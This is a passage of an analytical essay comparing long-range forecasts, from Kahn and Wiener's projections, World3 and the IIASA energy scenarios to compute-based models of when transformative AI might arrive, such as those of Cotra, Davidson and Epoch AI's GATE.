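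It could also mislead a writer who inferred too much from it. The Virginia Quarterly Review essay argued that only rich societies could afford the coming medicine, and said that by 2000 people in the West might live more than a century, against a little over 60 years for the poor. Life expectancy in 2000 was about 77 years in the United States and 63 in India. The essay also included evidence against its inference. Ceylon's income was only about 70% higher than India's, but its life expectancy had reached 59 in 1954, against 32 in India in 1951, largely through cheap measures such as spraying against mosquitoes.

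### Why population was easier

Kahn and Wiener projected population much more accurately than output. The table compares their population projections with the United Nations projections of the mid-1970s and the approximate populations in 2000, all in millions.

| | Kahn and Wiener (1967) | United Nations (mid-1970s) | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 6,400 | 6,253 | 6,150 |
| China | 1,300 | 1,148 | 1,260 |
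| India | 1,000 | 1,059 | 1,060 |
| Soviet Union (successor states in 2000) | 350 | 315 | 290 |
| United States | 320 | 264 | 282 |
| Brazil | 200 | 213 | 175 |
| Japan | 120 | 133 | 127 |

Kahn and Wiener's forecast of world population was about 4% too high, partly because errors for individual countries cancelled out. Their American figure was 13% too high, and their Soviet one about 20%. The naive projection of 7.2 billion would have been 17% too high for the world, so their judgement that growth would slow made the forecast more accurate.

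The United Nations figures come from *Population of the World and Its Regions 1975-2050* (1979), a paper that the demographer Nathan Keyfitz wrote mostly in 1976. Keyfitz argued that, barring major wars or famines, world population in 2000 had to be within 500 million of six billion. Many of the people of 2000 were already alive, and forecasters could predict deaths more closely than births. By 2050, far more of the population would be people not yet born, so he gave a wider range of seven to nine billion.

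There was also a ceiling on one cause of growth. The number of daughters a newborn girl can expect to have is a product:

daughters per newborn girl = chance of surviving to have children × daughters per surviving woman

In many countries, population growth had sped up mainly because a girl's chance of surviving to have children rose while fertility stayed level or fell slowly. That chance cannot exceed 100%, so once most girls survived to have children, better health could add little more to births, and falling fertility would slow growth.

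Compounding also matters less at low growth rates. Keyfitz calculated that four billion people growing by 1.8% a year from 1975 would become about 6.25 billion by 2000. Adding the first year's 72 million every year instead would give 5.8 billion, only 7% less. For American GNP growing at 5.1% a year, adding the first year's $35 billion every year gives about $1,900 billion in 2000, while compounding gives twice as much.

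Population forecasters also had trouble with starting figures. Estimates of China's yearly increase in the mid-1970s ranged from 7 million to 22 million, and Keyfitz pointed out that a disagreement of even 7 million a year would amount to 175 million people by 2000. Keyfitz's forecast also covered a period about nine years shorter than Kahn and Wiener's.

### The optimistic bias

Kahn and Wiener knew that their economic projections leaned optimistic. The economics chapter of their book begins with a section titled "The Optimistic Bias", and in Daedalus they described their grouping of countries in 2000 as optimistic on the whole. Their reason was that governments had learned to keep their economies reasonably stable and growing. They wrote that they would not have been so optimistic if the postwar world had swung between boom and depression as the interwar world did.

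That is a reasonable condition, of the kind that readers of the 1935 population forecast forgot. But the rich countries avoided another Great Depression and American growth was still far below the best estimate, so stability was not enough to produce growth near 5% a year.

Kahn defended the optimism in later work. In *The First Task*, Kahn, Brown and Martel agreed that an attractive picture of the future was good for morale, but insisted that they would willingly paint a bleak one if the evidence called for it. Hudson Institute's *Introduction to World Economic Development* likewise maintained that projections that looked optimistic beside most current writing were largely just realistic. Accuracy is the right standard, and by that standard the 1967 estimate for the United States was too optimistic, while ruling out rapid Chinese growth was too pessimistic. Lowering all the forecasts to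 correct for optimism would therefore have made the Chinese one worse.

Some critics objected to the whole exercise. In *Take Today* (1972), the media theorist Marshall McLuhan and his co-author Nevitt complained that such "merely quantitative projections" had no human content. The criticism is harsh, since Kahn and Wiener's book has a long chapter about work, values and boredom.

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books made a more exact criticism in 1968. The reviewer found the projections of GNP and population interesting and did not dispute the growth rates, but objected that the Commission on the Year 2000 treated growth as a self-evident benefit. Kahn and Wiener's postindustrial band implied an income of $16,000 to $64,000 for a family of four. The reviewer doubted that people this well off would still take the jobs the market offered, and thought society might need another way to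 allocate labour. At the $7,700 per head that Americans reached in 2000, a family of four would have had about $31,000, well inside that range, yet a larger share of the population was working than in 1965.

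## Did computer models tie stories more closely to their numbers?

Kahn and Wiener gave all eight of their political worlds much the same economic growth, and their method had no equation linking politics to output. A computer model consists of equations linking quantities, so the modeller has to write down how a change in one affects the others. *Global Models, World Futures, and Public Policy* (1982), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, lists this among the advantages of computer models, because other people can then examine the assumptions and find conflicts between them. Critics did this with the best-known models of the 1970s, and some reran them with their own assumptions.

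### Stocks, flows and collapse

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led by Dennis Meadows produced *The Limits to Growth* (1972) for the Club of Rome, an international group of businessmen, academics and civil servants. The team developed its model, World3, from one that the MIT engineer Jay Forrester sketched on the flight home from a Club meeting in 1970.

American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) describes World3 as a system of vats, pipes and valves. Each vat holds a stock, such as people, farmland or industrial capital, and the valves control the flows in and out. Every stock changes by the same rule:

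new stock = old stock + time step × (inflow − outflow)

For population, the inflow is births and the outflow is deaths. The stock of non-renewable resources has no inflow, so it can only shrink.

The flows depend in turn on the stocks, which creates feedback loops. Factories produce output, and some of it is used to build more factories, so industrial capital grows exponentially. But factories also use up resources. As the easiest deposits run out, a growing share of capital has to go into extracting what is left. Growth ends when too little capital remains to replace factories as they wear out. Population and pollution respond after a delay, so they keep rising after industry has peaked.

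The simulation runs from 1900 to 2100. Its standard run assumes no major change in the physical, economic or social relationships of the past. According to *Major Global Modeling Studies*, a chapter of the OTA report, food, industrial output and population grow in this run until dwindling resources slow industry. The shortage of food and medical services then raises the death rate. Resources run out by the middle of the 21st century.

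Meadows's team then tried more favourable assumptions. With twice the resources, industry grows for longer and pollution brings it down instead. The team also tried extensive recycling, strict pollution control, doubled crop yields and perfectly effective birth control. None of these measures, alone or together, delayed the collapse past 2100.

Exponential growth explains why a larger stock helps so little. If a resource would last S years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate g, it will last

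years = ln(1 + g × S) ÷ g

A supply that would last 250 years at a constant rate of use lasts only 60 if use grows by 4% a year. Doubling the supply extends that to 76 years.

World3 avoided collapse only in runs where growth stopped. To find one, the team worked backwards from a world that could sustain itself and meet everyone's basic needs. In that run, from 1975 the average family wants two children, investment only replaces worn-out capital, and each unit of output uses a quarter of the resources and produces a quarter of the pollution that it did in 1970.

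This ties the story to the model much more tightly than anything in the Standard World. A writer who accepts World3's equations cannot describe growth continuing steadily to 2100, even after assuming twice the resources. But the conclusion then depends on the equations, and the stock rule is the least doubtful of them. By American Scientist's count, World3 has about 150 equations, of which only 33 describe stocks and flows. The rest describe how one thing affects another, using more than 400 constants and starting values.

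World3's modellers still had to choose how to combine the effects of health services, food, pollution and crowding on life expectancy, and no law of nature favours adding them over multiplying them. If the effects are added, a total loss of health services removes only one of them, whereas if they are multiplied, the same loss reduces life expectancy to zero. The team chose to multiply, and kept life expectancy between 20 and 80 years to prevent absurd results.

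### What the Sussex group changed

*Thinking about the future*, a 1973 University of Sussex book by Cole, Freeman and colleagues, examined World3 sector by sector. It appeared in the United States as *Models of doom*, with a reply from the Meadows team.

*The Limits to Growth* mostly treated technical progress as a one-time improvement. If each unit of output causes a quarter as much pollution as before, for example, but output grows by 4% a year, total pollution returns to its old level in about 35 years. In its most damaging test, the Sussex group instead let technology improve by a percent or two every year, both in finding and recycling resources and in controlling pollution. The group reported that this postponed the collapse indefinitely.

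The table applies the same idea to the 250-year supply, with output growing by 4% a year.

| Assumption | Years until the resource runs out |
|---|---|
| No improvement | 60 |
| Twice the stock | 76 |
| Resource use per unit of output falls by 2% a year | 90 |
| Resource use per unit of output falls by 4% a year | 250 |
| Resource use per unit of output falls by 4.4% a year | never |

A steady improvement of 2% a year therefore helps more than doubling the stock does. It still doesn't prevent exhaustion here, because output grows at 4% a year forever. In World3, resource use per person levels off at high incomes, so a smaller rate of improvement is enough to prevent it.

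Other critics got similar results from Forrester's earlier version of the model. Robert Boyd added a technology variable in 1972 and produced a prosperous world instead of a collapsing one. *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox 1976) also cites a test in which Oerlemans and two colleagues let society react to worsening conditions and found grounds for hope. The Sussex group likewise argued that people would react, because pollution is worst in particular places and the people who live there would demand action long before it threatened the whole world. World3 left out this local warning because it combined all pollutants everywhere into one figure.

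The Meadows team replied that technology costs money, takes time and can't keep improving exponentially just because a computer model assumes it will. They also said that the two sides had different views of humanity's place in the world, and that they saw no objective way to decide between them. The point about technology is a good one, since the Sussex group assumed its improvements cost nothing. But it's an argument for estimating the cost and delay of new technology, which the 1972 runs hadn't done either. Hecox fairly adds, in the team's defence, that the critics hadn't explained why societies would recognise slow problems in time.

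In later editions of the book, the authors accepted part of the criticism. According to American Scientist, they made only subtle changes to the model in 1992 and 2004 and repeated their conclusions. But they did test technology that improved by up to 4% a year, with a delay and a cost. In the scenario with the most technology, according to Herrington (2022), the world avoids outright collapse but still suffers some decline, because innovation takes resources away from farming, health and education. In 1972, no combination of technologies had prevented collapse in the model.

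The evidence since then is inconclusive. Graham Turner found a close match between the model and data for 1970 to 2000, but nearly all the scenarios show growth in those years, so the match provides little evidence about later years. According to Branderhorst (2020), who now publishes as Herrington, welfare in the business-as-usual scenario stops rising around 2020 and collapse begins around 2030, so the present decade is a far better test than 1970 to 2000.

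Two groups have also updated the model with newer data. The website Resilience quotes one study, which found that several variables would peak between 2024 and 2030 because of resource depletion, with pollution peaking only near the end of the century. The researchers warned that the connections in World3 come from a growing world and would probably change in a shrinking one. Cambridge Network's *Innovations delay population collapse* reports the other update, in which researchers at Anglia Ruskin University found that capital had become more productive, crop yields had risen further and countries had spent more on fighting pollution than the 1972 team expected. They concluded that some of the original assumptions were too pessimistic but that the limits remained. Newer data have thus changed the date and cause of the collapse, but whether it happens in the model depends on how technology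 is treated.

### A slowdown caused by wealth

Hudson Institute's *Hudson Standard World #1* (1974), by Kahn and Leon Martel, began with an explicit answer to *The Limits to Growth*. Kahn and Martel used much the same recent figures. World population was growing by about 2% a year, and gross world product had grown by 5% a year between 1950 and 1970. They agreed that neither trend could continue, but they projected that both curves would reach an inflection point within about a decade and flatten into an S.

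They expected gross world product of about $10 trillion in 1985 and $15 trillion to $20 trillion in 2000, in 1974 dollars. It would eventually settle between $100 trillion and $1,000 trillion, probably nearer the lower figure. Population would level off at 10 to 30 billion after one or two centuries. As people became richer, safer and more urban, they would have fewer children, and slower population growth would then slow the economy.

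World3 contains part of this mechanism, because its birth rates fall as industrial output per person rises. But in the standard run, resources run short before most of the world is rich enough to have small families, whereas Kahn and Martel assumed that resources would last until then.

The two accounts also lead to opposite advice. If scarcity ends growth, rich countries should stop expanding, but if affluence ends it, they should grow quickly and help others do the same, as Kahn and Martel recommended. They thought technical solutions could usually cut pollution by a factor of 10 to 100, while doing less of the polluting activity would cut it by a factor of 2 to 10. But 115 years of 4% growth would cancel out even a 100-fold cut, so their story depends on growth levelling off along the S-shaped curve as well as on technology.

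The curve is the weakest part of the projection, because Kahn and Martel gave no equation for how income slows growth. They expected income per head at the end of the 21st century to be between $5,000 and $25,000, most likely nearer the bottom. But Americans already had about $6,600 in 1974, and affluence had not stopped their economy from growing. The whole world might lose interest in growth at a lower income than that, but this needs an argument.

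A computer would also have revealed a smaller inconsistency. Kahn and Martel put income per head in 1985 at about $1,800. Dividing $10 trillion by $1,800 gives 5.6 billion people, but the 1974 population of four billion, growing by 2% a year, would have been just under five billion in 1985.

*The Next 200 Years* (1976), which Kahn wrote with William Brown and Martel, extended the same story. According to Hudson Institute's summary, the book argued that the earth could support ten times as many people and one or two hundred times the output, but Kahn and his colleagues expected population to stabilise at two or three times its 1970s level and output at twenty or thirty times. Output would have to grow only 1.5% to 1.7% a year to rise that much in two centuries. They gave the higher figures to show that their forecast left a wide margin, so that social and cultural changes would slow growth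 long before any physical limit did.

World population growth had already peaked in the late 1960s, so Kahn and Martel were right about the peak but dated it a little too late. This doesn't decide between them and Meadows, because both accounts had output still growing in 2000. Their broadly similar figures for the rest of the twentieth century were consistent with either later collapse or lasting wealth.

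### The hand calculator test

World3 was small compared with the models of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna where Eastern and Western countries worked together during the Cold War. IIASA's energy study took seven years, cost about $6.5 million and involved more than 140 scientists. The final report, *Energy in a Finite World* (1981), contained a high and a low scenario for world energy up to 2030.

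Three models produced the scenarios. The first turned assumptions about population, economic growth and ways of life into a demand for energy. The second, MESSAGE, found the cheapest way to meet that demand, within limits on how fast each source could expand. The third worked out what this would cost the economy. In the published diagram, the results fed back into the assumptions about growth, and the cycle repeated until the assumptions and results were consistent.

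Bill Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to study these models. His working paper *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin 1983) examined what the models added to their inputs. Keepin ignored the models' internal workings and tried to reproduce their results with a hand calculator.

The test for oil covered a region made up mainly of Western Europe, Japan and Australia. The inputs divided the region's oil into three classes:

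| Class of oil | Amount (terawatt-years) | Cost per barrel (1975 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly conventional | 17.5 | $12.30 |
| Some undiscovered and unconventional | 3.3 | $20.40 |
| Shale, tar sands, polar and similar | 121.4 | $25.60 |

(A terawatt-year is the energy that a trillion watts supplies in a year. The world then used about eight a year.) The inputs also limited how much oil the region could extract or import in each five-year period. Keepin used up the cheapest oil first, at the highest rate allowed, and moved to the next class when that ran out, which happened between 2020 and 2025 in the high scenario. Imports equaled the maximum allowed in each period.

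Keepin called this sketch a "scenariette" and expected it to resemble the real scenario only roughly, but the published results lay almost exactly on the sketched curves. Coal and gas required no calculation, because the model's output matched its input limits. The high scenario may have matched so closely because it had reached every limit, so Keepin repeated the test on the low one and found nearly the same agreement.

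The second test was for sensitivity. MESSAGE is a linear programme, so it picks the cheapest combination of technologies allowed by a set of limits. If one kind of power station costs 98 and another 100, the programme builds as much of the first as the limits permit. If the two costs are swapped, it favours the second instead. In the IIASA scenarios, fast breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they use, had a large share because of a 2% cost advantage that began 25 years in the future. Nobody can estimate costs that far ahead to within 2%. Yet the study reached conclusions that its leader, Wolf Häfele, described as "robust", including one that implied opening a nuclear power station every few days for fifty years.

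In another test, Keepin raised nuclear costs by 16% and the limit on coal by what the paper called 7%, and calculated that nuclear power would disappear from North America by 2030 in the low scenario. Keepin published the analysis more widely as *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984) and in a *Nature* article with Brian Wynne, who had studied the project's institutional side.

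Häfele and Rogner (1984), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?*, replied that Keepin had misunderstood the purpose of the models. They wrote that physicists use models to predict and economists use them to project trends over a few years, whereas the IIASA models served only to keep a large and detailed picture consistent. Experts had spent years working out limits such as how much coal Europe could mine and how much its harbours could handle. The rebuttal repeats the phrase "nothing easier than a solved problem" to argue that once somebody had found those limits, it was easy to follow them with a calculator.

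This is a reasonable defence of the study, but it supports the criticism of the models, because the limits came from expert judgement and MESSAGE carried them through to its results. Häfele and Rogner also agreed that linear programmes switch between solutions at the slightest cost advantage. They explained that the breeder's advantage reflected an earlier finding that ordinary reactors would run short of uranium after 2020 or 2030. So the need for breeders was a premise, and the cost figures produced model results that matched it.

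They went further and ran MESSAGE again with Keepin's changes. The table gives North American electricity in 2030, in gigawatt-years.

| Source | Original low scenario | Nuclear costs up 16%, coal limit up 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 52 | 382 |
| Ordinary nuclear reactors | 190 | 123 |
| Breeder reactors | 301 | 37 |

Nuclear power didn't disappear in the rerun, contrary to Keepin's claim. Häfele and Rogner also found that his 7% referred to the total over fifty years. By 2030, the coal limit in the paper was almost 40% above the original. Those are real errors, but even with a rise of only 7%, nuclear output in the rerun fell by two-thirds and breeder output by nearly nine-tenths. The rebuttal therefore strengthened the evidence against the forecast that North America would depend on breeders.

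The dispute over the feedback loop ended in a similar way. Keepin found that the loop in the diagram had never been run as a formal procedure. Häfele and Rogner answered that they had never claimed to have closed it, and that energy was too small a part of the economy for its costs to alter growth measurably. Economic growth was therefore an assumption in the IIASA scenarios, as it had been in Kahn and Wiener's eight worlds. Schrattenholzer (1992), in *The IIASA scenarios of 1981 compared with the IEW results of 1992*, noted that the criticism was still being discussed a decade after the study.

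### Storylines before models

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. The report openly reversed the usual order by starting with four storylines about the 21st century. Six modelling groups, one of them using MESSAGE, then put figures to the storylines. They produced forty scenarios, and the IPCC assigned no probabilities to them.

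In the A1 storyline, the world grows rich quickly, poor countries catch up, and population peaks around 2050 and then falls. A2 describes a divided world where poor countries catch up slowly and population keeps growing. B1 has the same population as A1 but turns towards services and clean technology, while B2 relies on local solutions. A1 has three versions that differ in their energy technology. The table compares the main scenario for each and gives carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in billions of tonnes of carbon.

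| Scenario in 2100 | Population (billions) | World output (trillions of 1990 dollars) | Yearly emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, fossil fuels | 7.1 | 525 | 30.3 |
| A1, balanced | 7.1 | 529 | 13.1 |
| A1, non-fossil | 7.0 | 550 | 4.3 |
| A2 | 15.1 | 243 | 28.9 |
| B1 | 7.0 | 328 | 5.2 |
| B2 | 10.4 | 235 | 13.8 |

The three versions of A1 have almost the same population and output, but emissions in one are seven times those in another. The difference comes from the choice of fuel, which the storyline specified in advance. Readers can't infer the storyline from emissions either, because a rich world of seven billion people and a much poorer one of fifteen billion end with emissions within 5% of each other.

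Using several models for each storyline was a sensible check, because it shows how much a result depends on one group's equations. But many of the forty scenarios shared the same figures for population and world output, so agreement on those figures isn't evidence that the storyline implies them.

The best-known attack came in 2003, when Ian Castles, a former head of the Australian Bureau of Statistics, and David Henderson, a former chief economist of the OECD, argued that the IPCC had measured income wrongly. It had converted currencies at market exchange rates, which understate incomes in poor countries, as they had understated Japan's in Kahn and Wiener's figures.

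The error would matter because the storylines assume that poor countries catch up. In 1990, average income in the rich countries was about 16 times that in the poor ones at market rates. In A1 the ratio falls to about 1.6 by 2100. If income per head in rich countries grows by 1.5% a year, it must grow by about 3.6% a year in poor countries, making them 51 times richer by 2100. If the true ratio in 1990 was only six, poor countries need growth of just 2.7% a year, which makes them 19 times richer. Castles and Henderson concluded that the scenarios exaggerated growth in poor countries and probably emissions too. They pointed out that the regional growth rates, applied country by country, would make even North Koreans richer than Americans by 2100.

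Nebojsa Nakicenovic and others who wrote the scenarios replied that the climate depends on carbon emissions, not on income in dollars. Emissions depend on income multiplied by energy use per dollar, and the choice of exchange rate changes both. If people in a poor country are three times as rich as the market rate suggests, they use only a third as much energy per dollar of income. Their income then has to grow less to match that of rich countries, but their energy use per dollar also has to fall less. If a scenario has them eventually using energy as people in rich countries do, it projects the same energy use with either exchange rate. Nakicenovic and his colleagues also said that the scenarios described large regions and were never meant for single countries.

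On emissions, the reply is mostly convincing. Several economists later found that the exchange rate made little difference when modellers used it consistently, although others found larger effects. Fossil emissions grew by nearly 3% a year in the decade after 2000, mainly because of China, so the scenarios had hardly exaggerated early growth. Castles and Henderson had a stronger case on income. Anyone who used the scenarios to judge how well poor countries could afford to protect themselves against climate change needed the right income figures, and the errors in those figures didn't cancel.

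Whether the Hudson Institute's projection for 2000 was right depends on the same choice. World output in 2000 was roughly $12 trillion in 1974 dollars at market exchange rates, which is below Kahn and Martel's range. Measured by what the money could buy, it was roughly $16 trillion, which is within the range.

### Assumptions and methods

The political scientist William Ascher had studied the same problem in *Forecasting* (1978), which compared several decades of American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology with what happened. He found that a forecast's accuracy depended far more on its core assumptions, such as how many children people would have, than on its method, and that an elaborate model couldn't make up for bad assumptions.

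The tests of the world models support this. Keepin got nearly the same scenario from the same assumptions with a hand calculator, and the Sussex group got a different future when it kept the method but changed an assumption about technology. Ascher mostly studied forecasts of single quantities over a few decades at most, which is weaker evidence about a century-long story with many parts, although assumptions have more time to go wrong over a longer period.

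Ascher also found that forecasters kept using assumptions after new data had contradicted them, a habit Ascher called "assumption drag". The best protection was to use recent assumptions, which is hard with a model that takes years to build. When the IIASA study began, forecasters were still considering world economic growth of 5% a year. By 1984, Häfele and Rogner wrote, nobody discussed such figures.

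## How do models turn computing power into a date for advanced AI?

In 2020, two researchers at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made long-range forecasts from different data. David Roodman extrapolated the output of the world economy, as Kahn and Wiener had done. Ajeya Cotra projected how much computing power companies would use to build AI. Both forecasts put a drastic change near the middle of the century.

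*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) assembles estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE, when about four million people lived on the equivalent of $400 a year, to 2019. Growth over that period was superexponential, and the best-fitting curve behaves like von Foerster's population curve. Output on the curve rises about sixtyfold each time the time left until 2047 shrinks tenfold, so it becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman then added random shocks for events such as plagues and wars, and ran the model 10,000 times from 2019. The median year in which output became infinite was again 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Like von Foerster's margin, this range doesn't account for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

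Roodman took the infinite output as a sign that something missing from the model would start to matter, not as a forecast. He traced the explosion to the assumption that richer societies spend more on research, which makes technology improve faster as output grows and so accelerates growth. In the standard growth model of the economist Robert Solow, technology improves at a fixed rate and the economy settles into steady growth. When Roodman also added natural resources that the economy uses up, output shot up and then collapsed, much as it does in World3.

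The curve implies that output should have grown about 2.5-fold between 2000 and 2019, but output only doubled. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, still gives 2047 as the median year, though he also says that, judging by present conditions, it is reasonable to expect growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less. He thought AI was the most likely cause of another explosion, but unlike Cotra's forecast, the model contains nothing about AI.

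### From dollars to a date

Cotra forecast "transformative AI", which another Open Philanthropy report defines as AI that makes gross world product grow by 20% to 30% a year, about ten times the current rate. Forecasts like Cotra's reach a date in a series of steps, starting with spending.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research institute Epoch AI, uses the example of Nvidia's H100 chip, which cost about $30,000 and could do about 10¹⁵ calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), a second. A company therefore got roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP a year for each dollar it spent on chips, or 10²⁷ FLOP a year for a billion dollars.

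The company uses the chips to train an AI model, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs better. If a billion dollars' worth of chips run for three months at 40% of top speed, they do 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the model's training compute.

Better algorithms reach the same performance with fewer calculations. If they need only a tenth as many as in some base year, 10²⁶ FLOP achieve what 10²⁷ FLOP would have achieved then. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by this gain in efficiency, here a factor of 10, so it is 10²⁷ FLOP.

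The modeller then chooses a threshold, which is the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do a given job. The distances are so large that modellers measure them in orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten:

years to wait = orders of magnitude to the threshold ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

Suppose the threshold is 10³³ FLOP, six orders of magnitude above 10²⁷. Gains from spending, chips and algorithms multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. If spending adds 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, cheaper chips 0.1 and better algorithms 0.15, the total is 0.5 a year, and reaching the threshold takes twelve years. The table also covers thresholds three orders of magnitude lower and higher, and growth twice as fast.

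| Threshold (FLOP) | Wait at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year | Wait at 1 order of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 6 years | 3 years |
| 10³³ | 12 years | 6 years |
| 10³⁶ | 18 years | 9 years |

A modeller can thus misjudge the threshold by a factor of a thousand and miss the date by only three to six years, because exponential growth soon makes up the difference, just as it soon used up the extra resources in World3. An error in the growth rate applies to the whole period before the threshold is reached, so the further away the threshold is, the more the error shifts the date.

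### Cotra's biological anchors

Nobody knew how much compute it would take to train advanced AI, so Cotra estimated it by comparison with biology. One of her "anchors" was the computation a human brain performs, and another was the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution. She also varied how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years, since longer tasks take more compute to learn. She weighted the anchors by plausibility and combined them with projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency, which gave a median date of about 2050.

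The idea predates Cotra. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's speed to predict that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Cotra's innovation was to ask how much compute it takes to train a brain-like system, which is far more than it takes to run one.

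Critics attacked the anchors, which included the nervous systems of prehistoric worms. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a blog post that compares the forecast with later data, the extreme anchors roughly cancelled each other out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans hours to days ahead, hardly changes the result. The large error was in the growth rate. The table uses the post's figures, and the last row applies them to a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, about the size of the gap in Cotra's forecast.

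| | Forecast | Epoch AI's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |
| Time to cross twelve orders of magnitude | 22 years | 12 years |

About three-quarters of the error in effective compute came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She suspected that progress towards transformative AI would be slower because researchers could not work on it directly, so she lengthened the halving time to about two and a half years.

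That caution explains less than a third of the shortfall. Even the original 16 months implies growth of only 1.7 times a year. The image task was already easy by then, with little left to gain, and later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks. The measurement was sound but came from the wrong kind of task, so a small adjustment could not have fixed the problem.

Cotra published tools that let readers change her model's parameters. But Marius Hobbhahn, who later ran the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that the model used single values for chip prices and algorithmic efficiency instead of ranges. Its spread of dates therefore left out much of the uncertainty about growth, which a sensitivity analysis should have revealed. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely. By 2022, Cotra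 had moved her own median to 2040.

### AI that speeds up its own arrival

Cotra's model traces how spending leads to advanced AI, but leaves out how AI could speed up its own development. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy added this feedback. In its model, AI can do some of the work of designing chips and algorithms long before it can do every job, and the resulting faster progress brings forward the date when it can.

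In the best-guess version of Davidson's model, an AI trained with 10³² FLOP of effective compute can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and one trained with 10³⁶ can perform all of them. Between these points, the share rises with compute. If AI takes over a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies research output by at least 1 ÷ (1 − x). Running huge numbers of AIs on the automated tasks increases output further, but the tasks that only people can do limit the gain. Davidson guesses that the maximum multiplier is the cube of the minimum. Automating half of the tasks therefore multiplies output by between two and eight, and automating three-quarters multiplies it by between four and 64.

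This changes how much the threshold matters. Davidson's comparison gives the following dates, all with the threshold measured in terms of 2020 algorithms.

| FLOP needed for full automation | Cotra's method | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 2062 | 2050 |

Raising the threshold a millionfold delays the date by 19 years with Cotra's method and 12 with Davidson's. In Cotra's projection, spending on the largest training run almost stops growing once it reaches about $200 billion, so the last orders of magnitude take longest. In Davidson's, AI is already helping by then. But Davidson also widened the gap between the threshold for AI that can do 20% of tasks and the final threshold, from three orders of magnitude in the first row to six in the last. AI therefore starts helping earlier relative to the final goal, which partly explains why the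 delay is only 12 years.

In Davidson's Monte Carlo simulation of 10,000 runs, the median date for full automation was 2043, with a 10% chance that it would happen before 2030 and at least a 10% chance that it would not happen this century. Letting AIs think for longer in place of some training made the best-guess date about five years earlier, which probably explains why later accounts of the model give 2040.

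The report also ranks parameters by their effect on takeoff, which Davidson measured as the time from 20% to 100% automation. The compute needed for full automation had the largest effect, followed by the gap between the thresholds, then the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel and the returns to software research. Lowering the median compute requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ also moved the median date from 2043 to 2034. Davidson kept Cotra's slow rate of algorithmic progress, which he called conservative, and estimated that assuming a faster rate would bring the date forward by two to five years.

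John Crox reran the model in 2025 with Epoch AI's measurements and a lower threshold, and got a date of about 2030, Astral Codex Ten reports. The measurements alone moved the date only to about 2034. Crox set the new threshold by estimating that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks and working upwards from there. The measurements replaced a forecast with data, but the threshold is still a guess, though now one informed by real systems.

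### A model that decides how much to invest

Cotra and Davidson both had to assume how fast spending on AI would rise. Davidson assumed that investment would speed up once the world "wakes up", which happens in his model when AI can automate 6% of tasks. *GATE* instead calculates investment within the model. AI automates tasks, which raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more chips and research. The IIASA energy study included this kind of feedback in its diagram but never ran it.

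In GATE, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to make consumption over time as valuable as possible. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly what AI will be able to do at each level of compute, so it invests enormous sums years in advance. Real investors don't know this, and they can't capture all the benefits of their research. Epoch AI therefore built two optional additions, one for uncertainty and one for benefits that go to others, and both reduce investment.

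GATE also represents compute in more detail. In the model, building chip factories quickly costs more than building them slowly, and both chips and algorithms approach physical limits. Better algorithms make every existing chip more useful, whereas better chip designs affect only new purchases. An AI can also make up for a smaller training run by using more compute on each task. Replacing one order of magnitude of training compute takes one or two orders of magnitude more compute per task. At the less favourable rate, a system trained with 10³⁰ FLOP that uses a hundred times the usual compute per task performs like one trained with 10³¹. Beyond a few orders of magnitude, extra compute per task can no longer substitute for a larger training run.

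According to the AI Futures Project, GATE gives 2034 for human-level AI with its median parameters. Epoch AI says the crucial parameters include the compute needed for full automation, the returns to research, the cost of expanding quickly, and how far human work limits what AI work can achieve. Only some of these are economic. Modelling the whole economy gives a reason for the spending on compute, but the modeller still has to supply the amount needed for full automation.

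### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the same arithmetic famous in 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. The first essay, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, argues that it is "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher. Aschenbrenner based this on counting orders of magnitude, without a simulation or an explicit threshold.

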